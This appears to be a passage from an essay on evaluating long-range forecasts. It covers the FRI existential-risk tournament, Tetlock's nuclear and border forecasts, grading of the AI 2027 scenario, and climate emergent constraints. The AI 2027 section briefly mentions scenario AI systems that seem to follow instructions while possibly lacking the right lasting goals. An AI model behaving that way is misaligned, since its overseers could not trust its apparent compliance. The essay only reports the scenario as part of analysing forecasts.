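The two groups disagreed most about the distant future. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

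By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published a report on the forecasts' accuracy that September. The table gives the technology results from its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The climate rows show median forecasts, and the AI rows show the probability each group gave to what happened.

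| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO2 captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 Mt | 0.60 Mt | 0.01 Mt |
| AI score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | Achieved |
| AI score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | Achieved |
| AI score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | Achieved |
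| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | July 2025 |

Superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. The experts in each field expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

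FRI then compared each participant's accuracy with their forecasts of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An organiser would probably have formed much the same view of these risks from the most accurate participants as from the least accurate.

### What the missing correlation means

FRI compared short-range accuracy with people's beliefs about 2100, not with their accuracy about 2100, so a correlation of zero doesn't show that short-range skill is useless at long range. Suppose the true risk is 5%, the best short-range forecasters answer between 3% and 7%, and the worst answer anything from 0% to 10%. Short-range accuracy would then be a good sign of long-range accuracy, yet it would have no correlation with how high people's forecasts were. An evaluator could look for this pattern by checking whether forecasters with good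 short-range accuracy agree with each other more than the others do, although they might agree because they share a mistake.

The tournament could also have missed a real correlation. If all 169 participants had usable scores, a measured correlation of zero would rule out anything stronger than about 0.15 in either direction. But 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. If luck caused 70% of the variation in scores, a correlation of 0.25 between real skill and beliefs about 2100 would appear as only 0.14. The four AI outcomes also probably share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they provide much less evidence than four unrelated events would.

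The participants also varied little in skill. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. A study that included more of them might find a correlation, but that correlation would help little in choosing between two experts.

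Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or improbable events that didn't happen. Someone who expects things to stay the same scores well on such questions. That person would also give human extinction a probability near zero whatever the real risk was, so their good score is weak evidence that their extinction forecast is right.

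The opposite errors on AI and climate technology make the overall scores even harder to interpret. Suppose an optimist about technology gives a probability of 0.25 to an AI milestone that is reached and 0.7 to a target for cheap hydrogen that is missed, while a sceptic gives them 0.10 and 0.5. The optimist has a better Brier score on AI (0.56 against 0.81, where lower scores are better) and a worse one on hydrogen (0.49 against 0.25), so their averages are almost the same, at about 0.53. If optimists about technology also worry more about AI, accuracy on AI questions might correlate with high forecasts of AI risk while overall accuracy does not. An evaluator should therefore compare beliefs about a risk with accuracy on related questions, though four AI benchmarks are too few for this.

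Some people's views differ only at long range. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They suggest that people look for evidence to confirm their views when they are less likely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. But someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses humans would make the same forecasts. Short-range scores can't show which explanation is right, just as emissions in 2050 can't separate forecasters A and B.

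Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between groups did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts. The evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm was weak, and there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

### What the 2030 questions will add

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030 and covers global temperature, hydrogen costs, carbon capture, the share of electricity from solar and wind, and how many people in rich countries are in the labour force. FRI can then check whether the people who were accurate up to 2025 were also accurate about 2030, which is a more direct test of whether forecasting skill holds up over longer periods.

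Forecasters who are accurate in the near term may also be accurate later only because they were right about one trend. Someone who in 2022 expected rapid AI progress, for example, may do well on AI questions in both periods. The evidence would be stronger if accuracy on AI and climate technology up to 2025 also predicted accuracy on public health emergencies up to 2030.

Some of the questions will be informative only if they resolve one way. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, an evaluator comparing the two groups should multiply the odds in favour of the experts by nine, but if he doesn't, the odds should shift by only 9% in favour of the superforecasters. The temperature question will also provide little evidence about warming by 2100, because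 natural variation can hide the trend over so few years.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

A few older forecasts have had enough time to resolve. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, after a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether 40 borders or countries would change through secession, war or negotiation.

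Tetlock and colleagues chose events that are uncommon but not extremely rare. Within 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions had resolved as yes. They compared the forecasters with one baseline that always predicts no change and another that always gives the actual frequency of change in that period, which nobody could have known in advance. The table shows the Brier scores.

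| Subject and horizon | No change | Actual frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

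The nuclear experts clearly beat both baselines at 10 and 25 years. For the 25-year questions, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to the others, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Experts on borders had no advantage over non-experts, but both groups beat the baselines. As the horizon lengthened, errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

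These results are the best evidence here that short-range skill carries over to longer horizons, because the experts who did better at five years also did better at 25. But the same event can affect scores at every horizon. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so anyone who expected this in 1997 got credit at all three. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the study has many forecasts but few independent events. Its significance tests therefore probably make the experts' advantage look more certain than it is.

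Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They chose fairly easy questions and covered a calm period. Forecasters had only about a minute per country and had to answer in steps of 0.1, so 65% of the answers were zero. Some of these conditions made forecasting easier and others made it harder, so it is difficult to say how experts would do with better questions and more time.

The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Here are the average probabilities from the nuclear experts and the others.

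| Horizon | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, so the experts got better scores. But the groups gave nearly the same forecasts for 50 and 100 years, so knowing which group was more accurate wouldn't change an estimate of the risk by 2097. The ranking also depends heavily on one event. If a nuclear war had begun before 2007, the experts' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73.

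Even so, the two groups' numbers differ in a way that an evaluator could have noticed in 1997. If the risk is f every year, the risk over T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

The experts' averages imply an annual risk of about 0.5% over both 10 and 100 years. The non-experts' averages imply 1.4% over 10 years but only 0.5% over 100. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people stick too closely to their first number when the period gets longer. This is a simpler explanation than a belief that the danger will fall, though that belief would also be consistent with the forecasts. On the nuclear and border questions, the researchers found that most people who started at 0.1 or above raised their forecasts too little. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula, though a separate test found no significant effect of expertise.

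Tetlock and colleagues extended their error curves beyond 25 years. After a century, the nuclear experts' forecasts would still be more accurate than answering 0.5 every time, while forecasts about borders would be no better than that after a little over 50 years. Answering 0.5 is an easy standard to beat, because anyone who knew that 20% of borders would change could answer 0.2 every time and lower their error score from 0.25 to 0.16. The extended curves also assume that errors keep growing as they did between 1988 and 2022.

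### Old forecasts about technology

Technology forecasters have made thousands of long-range predictions, which should provide a much larger sample. But *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be, and how much should we rely on them?*, a review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, finds that many of these predictions are hard to score.

One 1975 forecast was that a satellite system would "acquire and relay data at gigabit rates" by 2000. It didn't specify a rate, or whether a single successful test would be enough. Another, from 1980, was that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was roughly 4% too high. That is impressive for most purposes, but the forecast had no range or probability, so we can't tell whether the forecaster was overconfident.

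Open Philanthropy adds that some precise forecasts cannot be checked because the data are secret or untrustworthy, or because an agency has stopped collecting them. Leaving out vague and uncheckable forecasts could bias the results, because people who state their forecasts precisely may also think more carefully, which would make the scorable forecasts better than average. Writing the resolution rules in advance, as FRI did, avoids much of this problem, but it is too late to do that for forecasts made in 1975.

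### Grading AI 2027

Forecasters can also publish a dated scenario of how a technology will develop, then check its early predictions against events. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published one called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI systems take over all the coding at a leading company in early 2027 and speed up AI research so much that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) exists by the end of that year.

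The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the pace of actual progress with the pace in the scenario. A score of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For example, the scenario had OpenAI's valuation rising from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after the scenario was published. The valuation reached $500 billion around October, after about six months, which is a third of the expected pace.

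Other results varied widely:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025. The scenario had it rising from 72% to 85%, so it made only about a fifth of the expected gain.
- Growth in computing power was mostly on pace.
- The estimated speed-up of AI research from using AI was well behind, but mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. As an AI Futures Project reply to a reader explains, a trial that found AI tools slowing programmers down came out after the scenario did.

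The overall pace was about 65%, but this number depends on how the group combined the results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged across categories to keep these from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace in the group's own model but only 0.66 times the pace in a published graph, which contained an error. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the overall pace at about 70–90%.

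The simplest way to use such a figure is to stretch the rest of the scenario's timeline to match. January 2027 in the scenario is 21 months after publication, which becomes 32 months at 65% of the pace. The rise from automated coding to superintelligence would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 70–90% of the pace, it would begin between about March and October 2027 and end between about May 2028 and March 2029. The February grading also adjusts for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moves its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

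The weakest step in this calculation is the assumption that a delay in the early stages predicts the delay in the later ones. Progress up to 2026 depended mostly on companies buying more computers and training better models. The later stages depend on how much AI speeds up research once it does most of that research, and on whether a shortage of computing power then becomes the main obstacle. A forecaster who expected the same events up to 2026 but thought automating research would take another 20 years would get the same grade.

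Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that survey respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But it notes that people can also expect a later date because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI. It describes this view of benchmarks as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and the company Mechanize. High benchmark scores in 2025 would therefore do little to settle their disagreement.

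An average pace can also hide an error in the input that matters most. In the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, a reader quotes Scott Alexander's retrospective on an earlier AI forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy, but the forecast still failed because it assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by less than four and the second by about 240.

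In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the group wanted the AI 2027 scenario to be as plausible as possible given its level of detail, and that working out a specific story is useful even if it is unlikely. The scenario's overall timing was close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the group began writing. AI progress slower than the scenario's is therefore some evidence against Kokotajlo's original timing, but it doesn't show that the group was overconfident, because the scenario has no probability attached.

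The group has moved its dates for reasons other than the pace. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, both later than the stretched scenario implied. In November, the AI Futures Project titled an update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. The August forecasts also apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and not if companies or governments slow it down.

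Other parts of such scenarios can't be graded yet. *AI 2027* describes AI systems that appear to follow their instructions but may not have lasting goals of the right kind, and a commenter on LessWrong points out that nobody can currently measure this. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades another set of AI predictions and lists an intelligence explosion in 2027–29 and superintelligence in the 2030s as pending.

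Near-term grades can still rule out some futures. Suppose someone gives superintelligence by 2030 a probability of 0.2. They think a pace of at least 65% is certain if superintelligence will arrive by then and has a probability of 0.5 if it won't. Seeing that pace should raise their probability of superintelligence by 2030 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33, while a slower pace would have reduced it to zero. The early grade can change the forecast this much only because they think superintelligence by 2030 requires rapid progress now. They still give a probability of 0.67 to progress keeping up through 2026 without superintelligence arriving by 2030.

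## Can something measured now narrow the distant outcome?

Forecasters A and B agree about emissions. But if emissions in 2050 are above today's level, A puts the probability of warming above 3°C by 2100 at 0.7, and B puts it at 0.2. If they disagree because they have different views of how the climate will respond to greenhouse gases, measurements made today might show who is closer to the truth.

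Climate scientists try to narrow long-range projections with emergent constraints, which are relationships across many climate models between something observable now and a future response. They have most often tried to narrow the equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the world would eventually warm if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled. An American report put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C in 1979, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013.

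### From many models to one estimate

Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, set out the usual calculation:

1. For each of M models, find the observable quantity x and the future response y.
2. Fit a straight line through the models, y = a + bx.
3. Measure x in the real world and read the estimate of y off the line.
4. Work out the uncertainty from the scatter of the models around the line and the error in the measurement.

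If we knew x exactly, the variance of the estimate would be

σ² = s² × [1 + 1/M + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xₘ − x̄)²],

where s² is the sum of the squared distances from the line divided by M − 2, and x̄ is the average of x across the models. The last term makes the estimate less certain when the real world is far from the typical model.

Suppose five models have these values.

| Model | Observable x | Sensitivity y (°C) |
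|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.1 |

The best-fitting line is y = 1.5 + 0.5x. If satellites measure x as 2, the estimate is 2.5°C, and the formula gives a variance of 0.017. A standard error of 0.5 in the measurement adds 0.5² × 0.5² = 0.0625 to that variance. The resulting 66% range is about 2.2–2.8°C, much narrower than the models' 2.1–4.1°C. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the measurement, so a better satellite would help more than extra models.

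An estimate like this could change a forecast for 2100 long before anyone knows whether S will happen. Suppose A thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the sensitivity is above 3°C. If S happens, A gives Y a probability of 0.9 with a high sensitivity and 0.3 with a low one. If S doesn't happen, the probabilities are 0.14 and 0.02. Weighted by the chances of high and low sensitivity, these average to A's conditional forecasts of 0.7 with S and 0.1 without it. If a measurement reduces the chance of a high sensitivity to one in three, the conditional forecasts become 0.5 and 0.06, and the implied forecast of Y falls from 0.34 to about 0.24.

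But A should make this change only if the line also holds for the real Earth. The model results show only that it holds across the models.

### Snow in spring and snow in a warmer century

One of the earliest constraints, on snow albedo feedback, is still among the most convincing. When the air warms, snow melts and exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and causes further warming. Hall and Qu (2006), in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*, studied this effect on the northern continents in 17 models. The drop in the land's reflectivity for each degree of warming varied by a factor of three across the models.

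Each spring, warming melts snow and darkens the land, as long-term warming does. Hall and Qu calculated how much reflectivity fell per degree of warming between April and May in each model's simulation of the 20th century, and compared this with the fall per degree between the 20th and 22nd centuries. The seasonal figure explained 92% of the variation in the long-term one, and the slope of the line was close to one. A model in which the land darkens too little per degree in spring will therefore also show too little darkening per degree over a century of warming.

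Hall and Qu then used nearly 20 years of satellite data to calculate the real seasonal figure. Three models came very close to it, while the effect was too weak in eleven and too strong in three. The range they gave for the real figure covers only the error from the short record. The satellites measured reflectivity at a single visible wavelength, and converting this to a figure for all sunlight could add an error that is hard to estimate. Still, the weakest models could be right only if the measured fall in reflectivity from April to May were twice the true fall.

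This constraint is persuasive because the observable and the future response involve the same snow on the same land, and snow adjusts to warmth within weeks. It also shows where to look for a model's mistake. Early results suggested that deep snow was too dark in models with a weak effect. But the constraint narrows only one of the processes that determine global warming, so it can't narrow Y much by itself.

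### Temperature swings and climate sensitivity

Cox, Huntingford and Williamson (2018), in *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability*, tried to narrow the range of estimates for climate sensitivity. The warming since 1880 didn't help them, because models with high and low sensitivities both reproduced it reasonably well. This is possible because more sensitive models respond more slowly, and models also differ in how much forcing they include and how much heat their oceans absorb.

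They looked instead at how temperature varies from year to year around the long-term trend. A climate that responds strongly to greenhouse gases is one that loses little extra heat when it warms, so it should also recover slowly from random disturbances. Its swings should be larger and last longer. Cox and colleagues combined both features in one measure,

Ψ = σ / √(−ln α),

where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly temperatures and α is the correlation between one year's temperature and the next. A simple theory predicted that the sensitivity would rise by about 12.2°C for each unit of Ψ, so a difference of 0.05 in Ψ would correspond to about 0.6°C. Across 16 models, one from each modelling centre, the slope was 12.1.

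The observed swings were smaller than those in the most sensitive models. This gave a sensitivity estimate of 2.8°C, with a 66% range of 2.2–3.4°C and a less than 1% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C. The 66% range was about 60% narrower than the IPCC's.

Cox and colleagues removed the warming trend by analysing the data 55 years at a time. That window length gave almost the smallest uncertainty, so choosing it probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The choice hardly affected the best estimate, but it did affect the width of the range. They defend it by pointing out that the slope at 55 years also agrees with the theory.

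*Climate constraint reflects forced signal*, a reply in the same journal, makes the more serious objection that Ψ mostly reflects the response to greenhouse gases and other forcings, not natural variability, and that the result depends on which models are included. If so, the agreement with the theory could be partly a coincidence, since the theory is about random disturbances.

### Finding relationships by searching

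Modern climate models produce so much data that some of it will match their climate sensitivity by luck. In *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining*, Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues (2014) showed how serious this problem is by using a computer to compare the sensitivities of 28 models with 41,741 measures of the present climate, such as the average, yearly variation and seasonal range of 48 variables in different places and seasons.

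When Caldwell and colleagues allowed for the similarities between models, the number of measures that correlated strongly with the sensitivity was not surprising, whatever number of independent models they assumed. More measures had a correlation stronger than 0.7 than in at least 95% of trials with random numbers when the trials treated the models as independent. But many models share code or come from the same centre, and strong correlations arise by chance more often when fewer models are independent. We would expect only one or two of 41,741 unrelated measures to pass 0.7 by chance with 28 independent models, but about 1,000 with ten.

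Some of the relationships may still be real, but a real, modest link would be lost among thousands of accidental ones. Caldwell and colleagues conclude that a constraint needs a convincing physical explanation, not just a strong correlation. An ordinary significance test is adequate when researchers start with an explanation and then test one relationship, but it proves much less when they find the relationship first, even though they can often think of an explanation afterwards.

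Schlund and colleagues describe a later study in which Caldwell's group examined 19 published constraints on climate sensitivity. The group judged only four credible, and the rest either implausible or impossible to test with its method.

### What happened when new models arrived

A new generation of models lets researchers test old constraints on data that weren't used to find them. Schlund and colleagues took 11 constraints published before the sixth round of the model comparison project (CMIP6) and recalculated each with the older CMIP5 models and with the CMIP6 models. They used the same observations both times, so any change came from the models. For six of the 11, the table shows how much of the variation in sensitivity the constraint explained and the resulting estimate with its 66% range.

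| What researchers measure | Explained, CMIP5 | Explained, CMIP6 | Estimate, CMIP5 (°C) | Estimate, CMIP6 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature swings (Cox and colleagues) | 31% | 1% | 3.0 ± 0.7 | 3.7 ± 1.1 |
| How low tropical clouds respond to sea temperature | 38% | 12% | 3.7 ± 0.6 | 4.3 ± 1.1 |
| Mixing of air in the lower atmosphere | 41% | 16% | 3.4 ± 0.7 | 3.7 ± 1.1 |
| Rainfall over the south-eastern Pacific | 33% | under 1% | 3.9 ± 0.7 | 3.8 ± 1.1 |
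| Cloud cover in the tropics and further south | 38% | 18% | 3.7 ± 0.6 | 4.2 ± 1.0 |
| Seasonal changes in low clouds over the sea | 5% | 62% | 3.4 ± 0.7 | 3.8 ± 0.7 |

Across all 11 constraints, the ranges became 51% wider on average and the best estimates rose by 12%. Eight constraints were statistically significant in the older models and five in the newer ones. If none of the relationships were real, we would expect about one in 20 to be significant by chance, so some of them probably contain useful information, though much less than the original studies suggested.

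When a relationship disappears, the line through the models becomes nearly flat, and the estimate is little more than the average of the models. This happened to the constraint from temperature swings. Its new estimate of 3.7°C is higher mainly because the new models are more sensitive on average, not because the swings provide evidence for a higher sensitivity.

The constraint in the last row of the table improved greatly, but its earlier results varied widely. It explained 38% of the variation among the CMIP5 models in the original study, but only 5% after Schlund and colleagues added 11 more models from the same generation. A relationship that depends this much on the choice of models could easily change again.

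Luck may explain some of the failures, but Schlund and colleagues think many are likely due to a change in the source of the models' disagreement. Ten of the 11 constraints depend directly or indirectly on clouds. The older models differed in sensitivity mostly because of low clouds over subtropical seas. In the newer ones, clouds over the Southern Ocean also matter a great deal, and measuring subtropical clouds reveals little about them. Such a measurement may still correctly show how subtropical clouds will respond. Schlund and colleagues therefore suggest treating such results as constraints on a particular process, as in Hall and Qu's study, and combining several to estimate the sensitivity.

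### When every model shares a mistake

A constraint can pass all these tests and still be wrong, because the models may have left out the same thing. Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues (2021), in *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*, show this with two very simple climate models. One treats the ocean as a single layer:

C × dT/dt = F − λT.

T is the warming, F the forcing, C the heat needed to warm the ocean by a degree, and λ the extra heat the Earth sends to space for each degree of warming. The other model adds a deep ocean that slowly absorbs heat from the surface layer.

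Sanderson and colleagues ran 50 versions of each model with different values for C, λ and the other settings. The forcing rose for 140 years and then stayed constant for another 140. They asked which quantities would predict the warming at the end of each period.

| Predictor | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Warming after 70 years | Predicts warming after 140 and 280 years | Predicts warming after 140 years, but is much worse for 280 |
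| λ | Predicts both almost perfectly | Weakly related |
| Temperature swings, measured much as Cox and colleagues did | Strongly related to both | Weakly related to warming after 140 years, hardly at all after 280 |

Someone who had only one-layer models would find several excellent constraints, each with a sound physical explanation, and would be confident but wrong because the real ocean has a deep layer. The relationships are strong because the models are too simple, with λ controlling almost everything in them. A very high correlation can therefore be a sign that the models are too alike.

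The complex models climate scientists use are far more realistic than these, but they also share simplifications. For example, many use similar formulas for how quickly soil releases carbon as it warms. Sanderson and colleagues argue that a constraint on this release might mostly measure one setting in that shared formula. They recommend using several lines of evidence and checking the assumptions the models share.

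In the two-layer model, as in Hansen's Scenario C, past warming becomes a poor guide to later warming once the forcing levels off. If S happens, it may therefore be a better guide to the following decades than it would be if emissions fell sharply.

### Constraints from recent warming

Several groups have used recent warming in this way, and their results held up much better when the models changed. *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models* (Tokarska, Stolpe and colleagues, 2020) found that, in both the old and the new generation, models that warmed faster in recent decades also projected more future warming. The study used trends from 1981 to 2014 and from 1981 to 2017, according to *Is the strong warming in some CMIP6 climate models likely?*, a summary by CONSTRAIN, the European research project behind it. Most of the highly sensitive new models had warmed faster than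 the real world.

Liang, Gillett and Monahan (2020), in *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming*, found a similar relationship in the new models with the trend from 1970 to 2014. Stolpe, Tokarska and colleagues (2020), in *Past warming trend*, a conference summary of the Tokarska study, report that the constraint lowered the new models' median warming projected for 2050 by more than 16% with high emissions and 14% with ambitious climate policy. For 2090, the reductions were more than 14% and 8%.

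These constraints had a clear physical basis and worked in two generations of models. They were also among the main reasons the IPCC lowered the top of its range in its latest assessment, which gives a likely sensitivity of 2.5°C to 4°C. But Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming* that the constraints are biased because nearly all the models simulate the wrong geographic pattern of recent warming.

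Armour and colleagues first repeated the standard calculation with 59 models. The observed trend of 0.18°C per decade from 1981 to 2014 gave a sensitivity of 2.7°C, with a 90% range of 1.5–3.9°C, similar to the results of the earlier studies. They then compared where warming had happened in the observations and in the models. Parts of the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean had cooled, while in the models the eastern Pacific and high latitudes tended to warm somewhat more than elsewhere. Warming in these regions changes clouds and other conditions in ways that cause further warming, so while they stay cool, the Earth sheds extra heat more easily than it will if they eventually warm.

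A rough formula shows how this could mislead us:

warming rate = growth in forcing / (κ + λ),

where κ is the heat that the ocean absorbs per degree of warming and λ is again the extra heat sent to space. The sensitivity is about 3.7 divided by λ. Suppose the forcing grows by 0.45 watts per square metre each decade and κ is 0.7. A world with a sensitivity of 2°C has a λ of 1.85 and warms by 0.18°C per decade, while one with a sensitivity of 4°C has a λ of about 0.93 and warms by 0.28°C. The observed 0.18°C therefore seems to rule out 4°C. But if a cool eastern Pacific has temporarily raised λ to 1.85, a world with a long-term sensitivity of 4°C would also have warmed by 0.18°C per decade.

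Armour and colleagues tested this idea by running the atmospheric parts of several models with observed sea temperatures. Even models with a high long-term sensitivity then behaved like less sensitive ones, in line with the observed warming. In supporting experiments with one full climate model, the pattern of warming became more realistic when the researchers pushed the model's winds towards the observed ones or added meltwater from Antarctica. They conclude that recent warming provides very little information about long-term sensitivity, and that evidence against high values has to come from elsewhere.

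This removes one reason for thinking that the sensitivity isn't high, but it doesn't show that it is. We also don't know how long the cool regions will stay cool. If they stay cool for most of the century, warming by 2100 will be lower than the long-term sensitivity suggests. A's forecast of 0.7 therefore depends partly on the future pattern of sea temperatures, which past models have simulated badly.

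### Using seasonal forecasts

Weather centres forecast whether the coming season will be unusually wet or warm, and they soon learn whether they were right. Palmer and co-authors (2008) proposed using the track record of these forecasts to adjust climate projections made with similar models.

Suppose a model's seasonal forecasts give a region a 60% chance of an unusually wet winter, the kind that normally comes about one year in three. If such winters follow only 45% of the time, the model exaggerates the increase. It forecasts a rise of 27 percentage points above the usual 33%, but the real rise is 12 points, or about 44% as large. If the same model projects that 80% of winters will be this wet by 2080, a rise of 47 points, scaling that rise by 44% gives an adjusted figure of 33 + 0.44 × 47, or about 54%.

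The approach has an advantage over emergent constraints because it compares models with what happened instead of with each other. Sanderson and colleagues mention an even faster version that uses errors appearing within hours of the start of a weather forecast. These errors can reveal faults in how a model handles clouds or rain, which may also affect its projections for 2100.

The main objection is that some processes matter only over long periods. The deep ocean hardly changes in a season, so a model that leaves it out might make good seasonal forecasts and poor projections for the next century. Conversely, a model may forecast next winter badly because scientists don't know the present state of the ocean well enough, which matters much less for the average climate of the 2080s. A poor seasonal record is therefore a reason to distrust a projection only if the cause of the seasonal errors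 would also cause errors in the projection.

### How economists estimate long-term effects

Economists also study outcomes that take decades to arrive, such as how a school programme affects earnings in middle age. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey et al., 2019) combines several early results to predict the later one. This method requires an older dataset in which both the early and the late results are known.

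Suppose a government trains a randomly chosen half of a group of farmers to plant trees and wants to know how much extra carbon their land will hold after 30 years. After three years, it knows only how many of the trees have survived.

1. Use old records to relate survival after three years to carbon after 30. Suppose land with 50% survival went on to store 110 tonnes per hectare and land with 80% survival stored 200, a difference of three tonnes for each percentage point.
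2. Use this relationship to predict the carbon on each farm in the new experiment. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Compare the average predictions for the two groups. If 70% of the trained farmers' trees survived and 60% of the others' did, the predictions are 170 and 140 tonnes, so the estimated effect is 30 tonnes.

With Z for the early results and L for the late one, the estimate is

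E[h(Z) given training] − E[h(Z) given no training],

where h(z) is the average of L in the old data when Z equals z.

The method depends on two conditions besides a fair comparison between the groups. The programme must affect the late result only through the early results. If trained farmers also choose species that store ten tonnes more at the same survival rate, the true effect is 40 tonnes, not the estimated 30. The relationship between early and late results must also be the same in the old and new settings. If droughts halve the carbon gained from each extra percentage point of survival, the true effect is only 15 tonnes.

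The first condition can fail in a less obvious way. In the old records, land with good soil probably had both higher survival and faster growth, so soil explained part of the three-tonne difference. Training farmers doesn't improve their soil, so the estimate would be too high even if training affected only survival. Including soil quality and early growth in the prediction would help, which is one reason to combine many early measures instead of relying on one.

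Athey and co-authors checked the method on a job-training experiment in California that followed people for nine years. Employment data from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one type of programme, and workers' early jobs are closely related to their later ones. The method would miss an effect that starts only after the early measurements, such as the loss of one tree species to disease after 20 years.

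### What supports the link

Economists have observed how early results relate to later ones, because an earlier group of people has already reached the later date. Their main worry is that the new setting differs from the old one. They can test for this before the final outcome is known, for example by checking whether first-year results predict fifth-year results equally well in both settings.

Climate scientists can't observe other Earths going through the same century, so they use models to link a present measurement to the distant outcome. They can support that link with physical theory, a similar process that happens every year, or new models built in different ways. Theory and a second generation of models both supported the constraints from recent warming, but the models shared an error that only a comparison with the observed pattern of warming revealed. Hall and Qu's constraint has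 firmer support because snow melts every spring, so scientists can check the actual process as well as the models.

Evidence from the distant past offers a partial test of how the climate responds to a large change. Researchers have used temperatures from the last ice age, for example, to constrain climate sensitivity. But Cox and colleagues point out that scientists know even less about the forcing in such periods than about the forcing since 1880.

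Someone forecasting Y can allow for these doubts without rejecting a constraint altogether. In the earlier example, a measurement lowered A's forecast from 0.34 to about 0.24 on the assumption that the models' relationship holds for the real Earth. If A thinks this assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and that the measurement is uninformative otherwise, the forecast should fall only to about 0.29.
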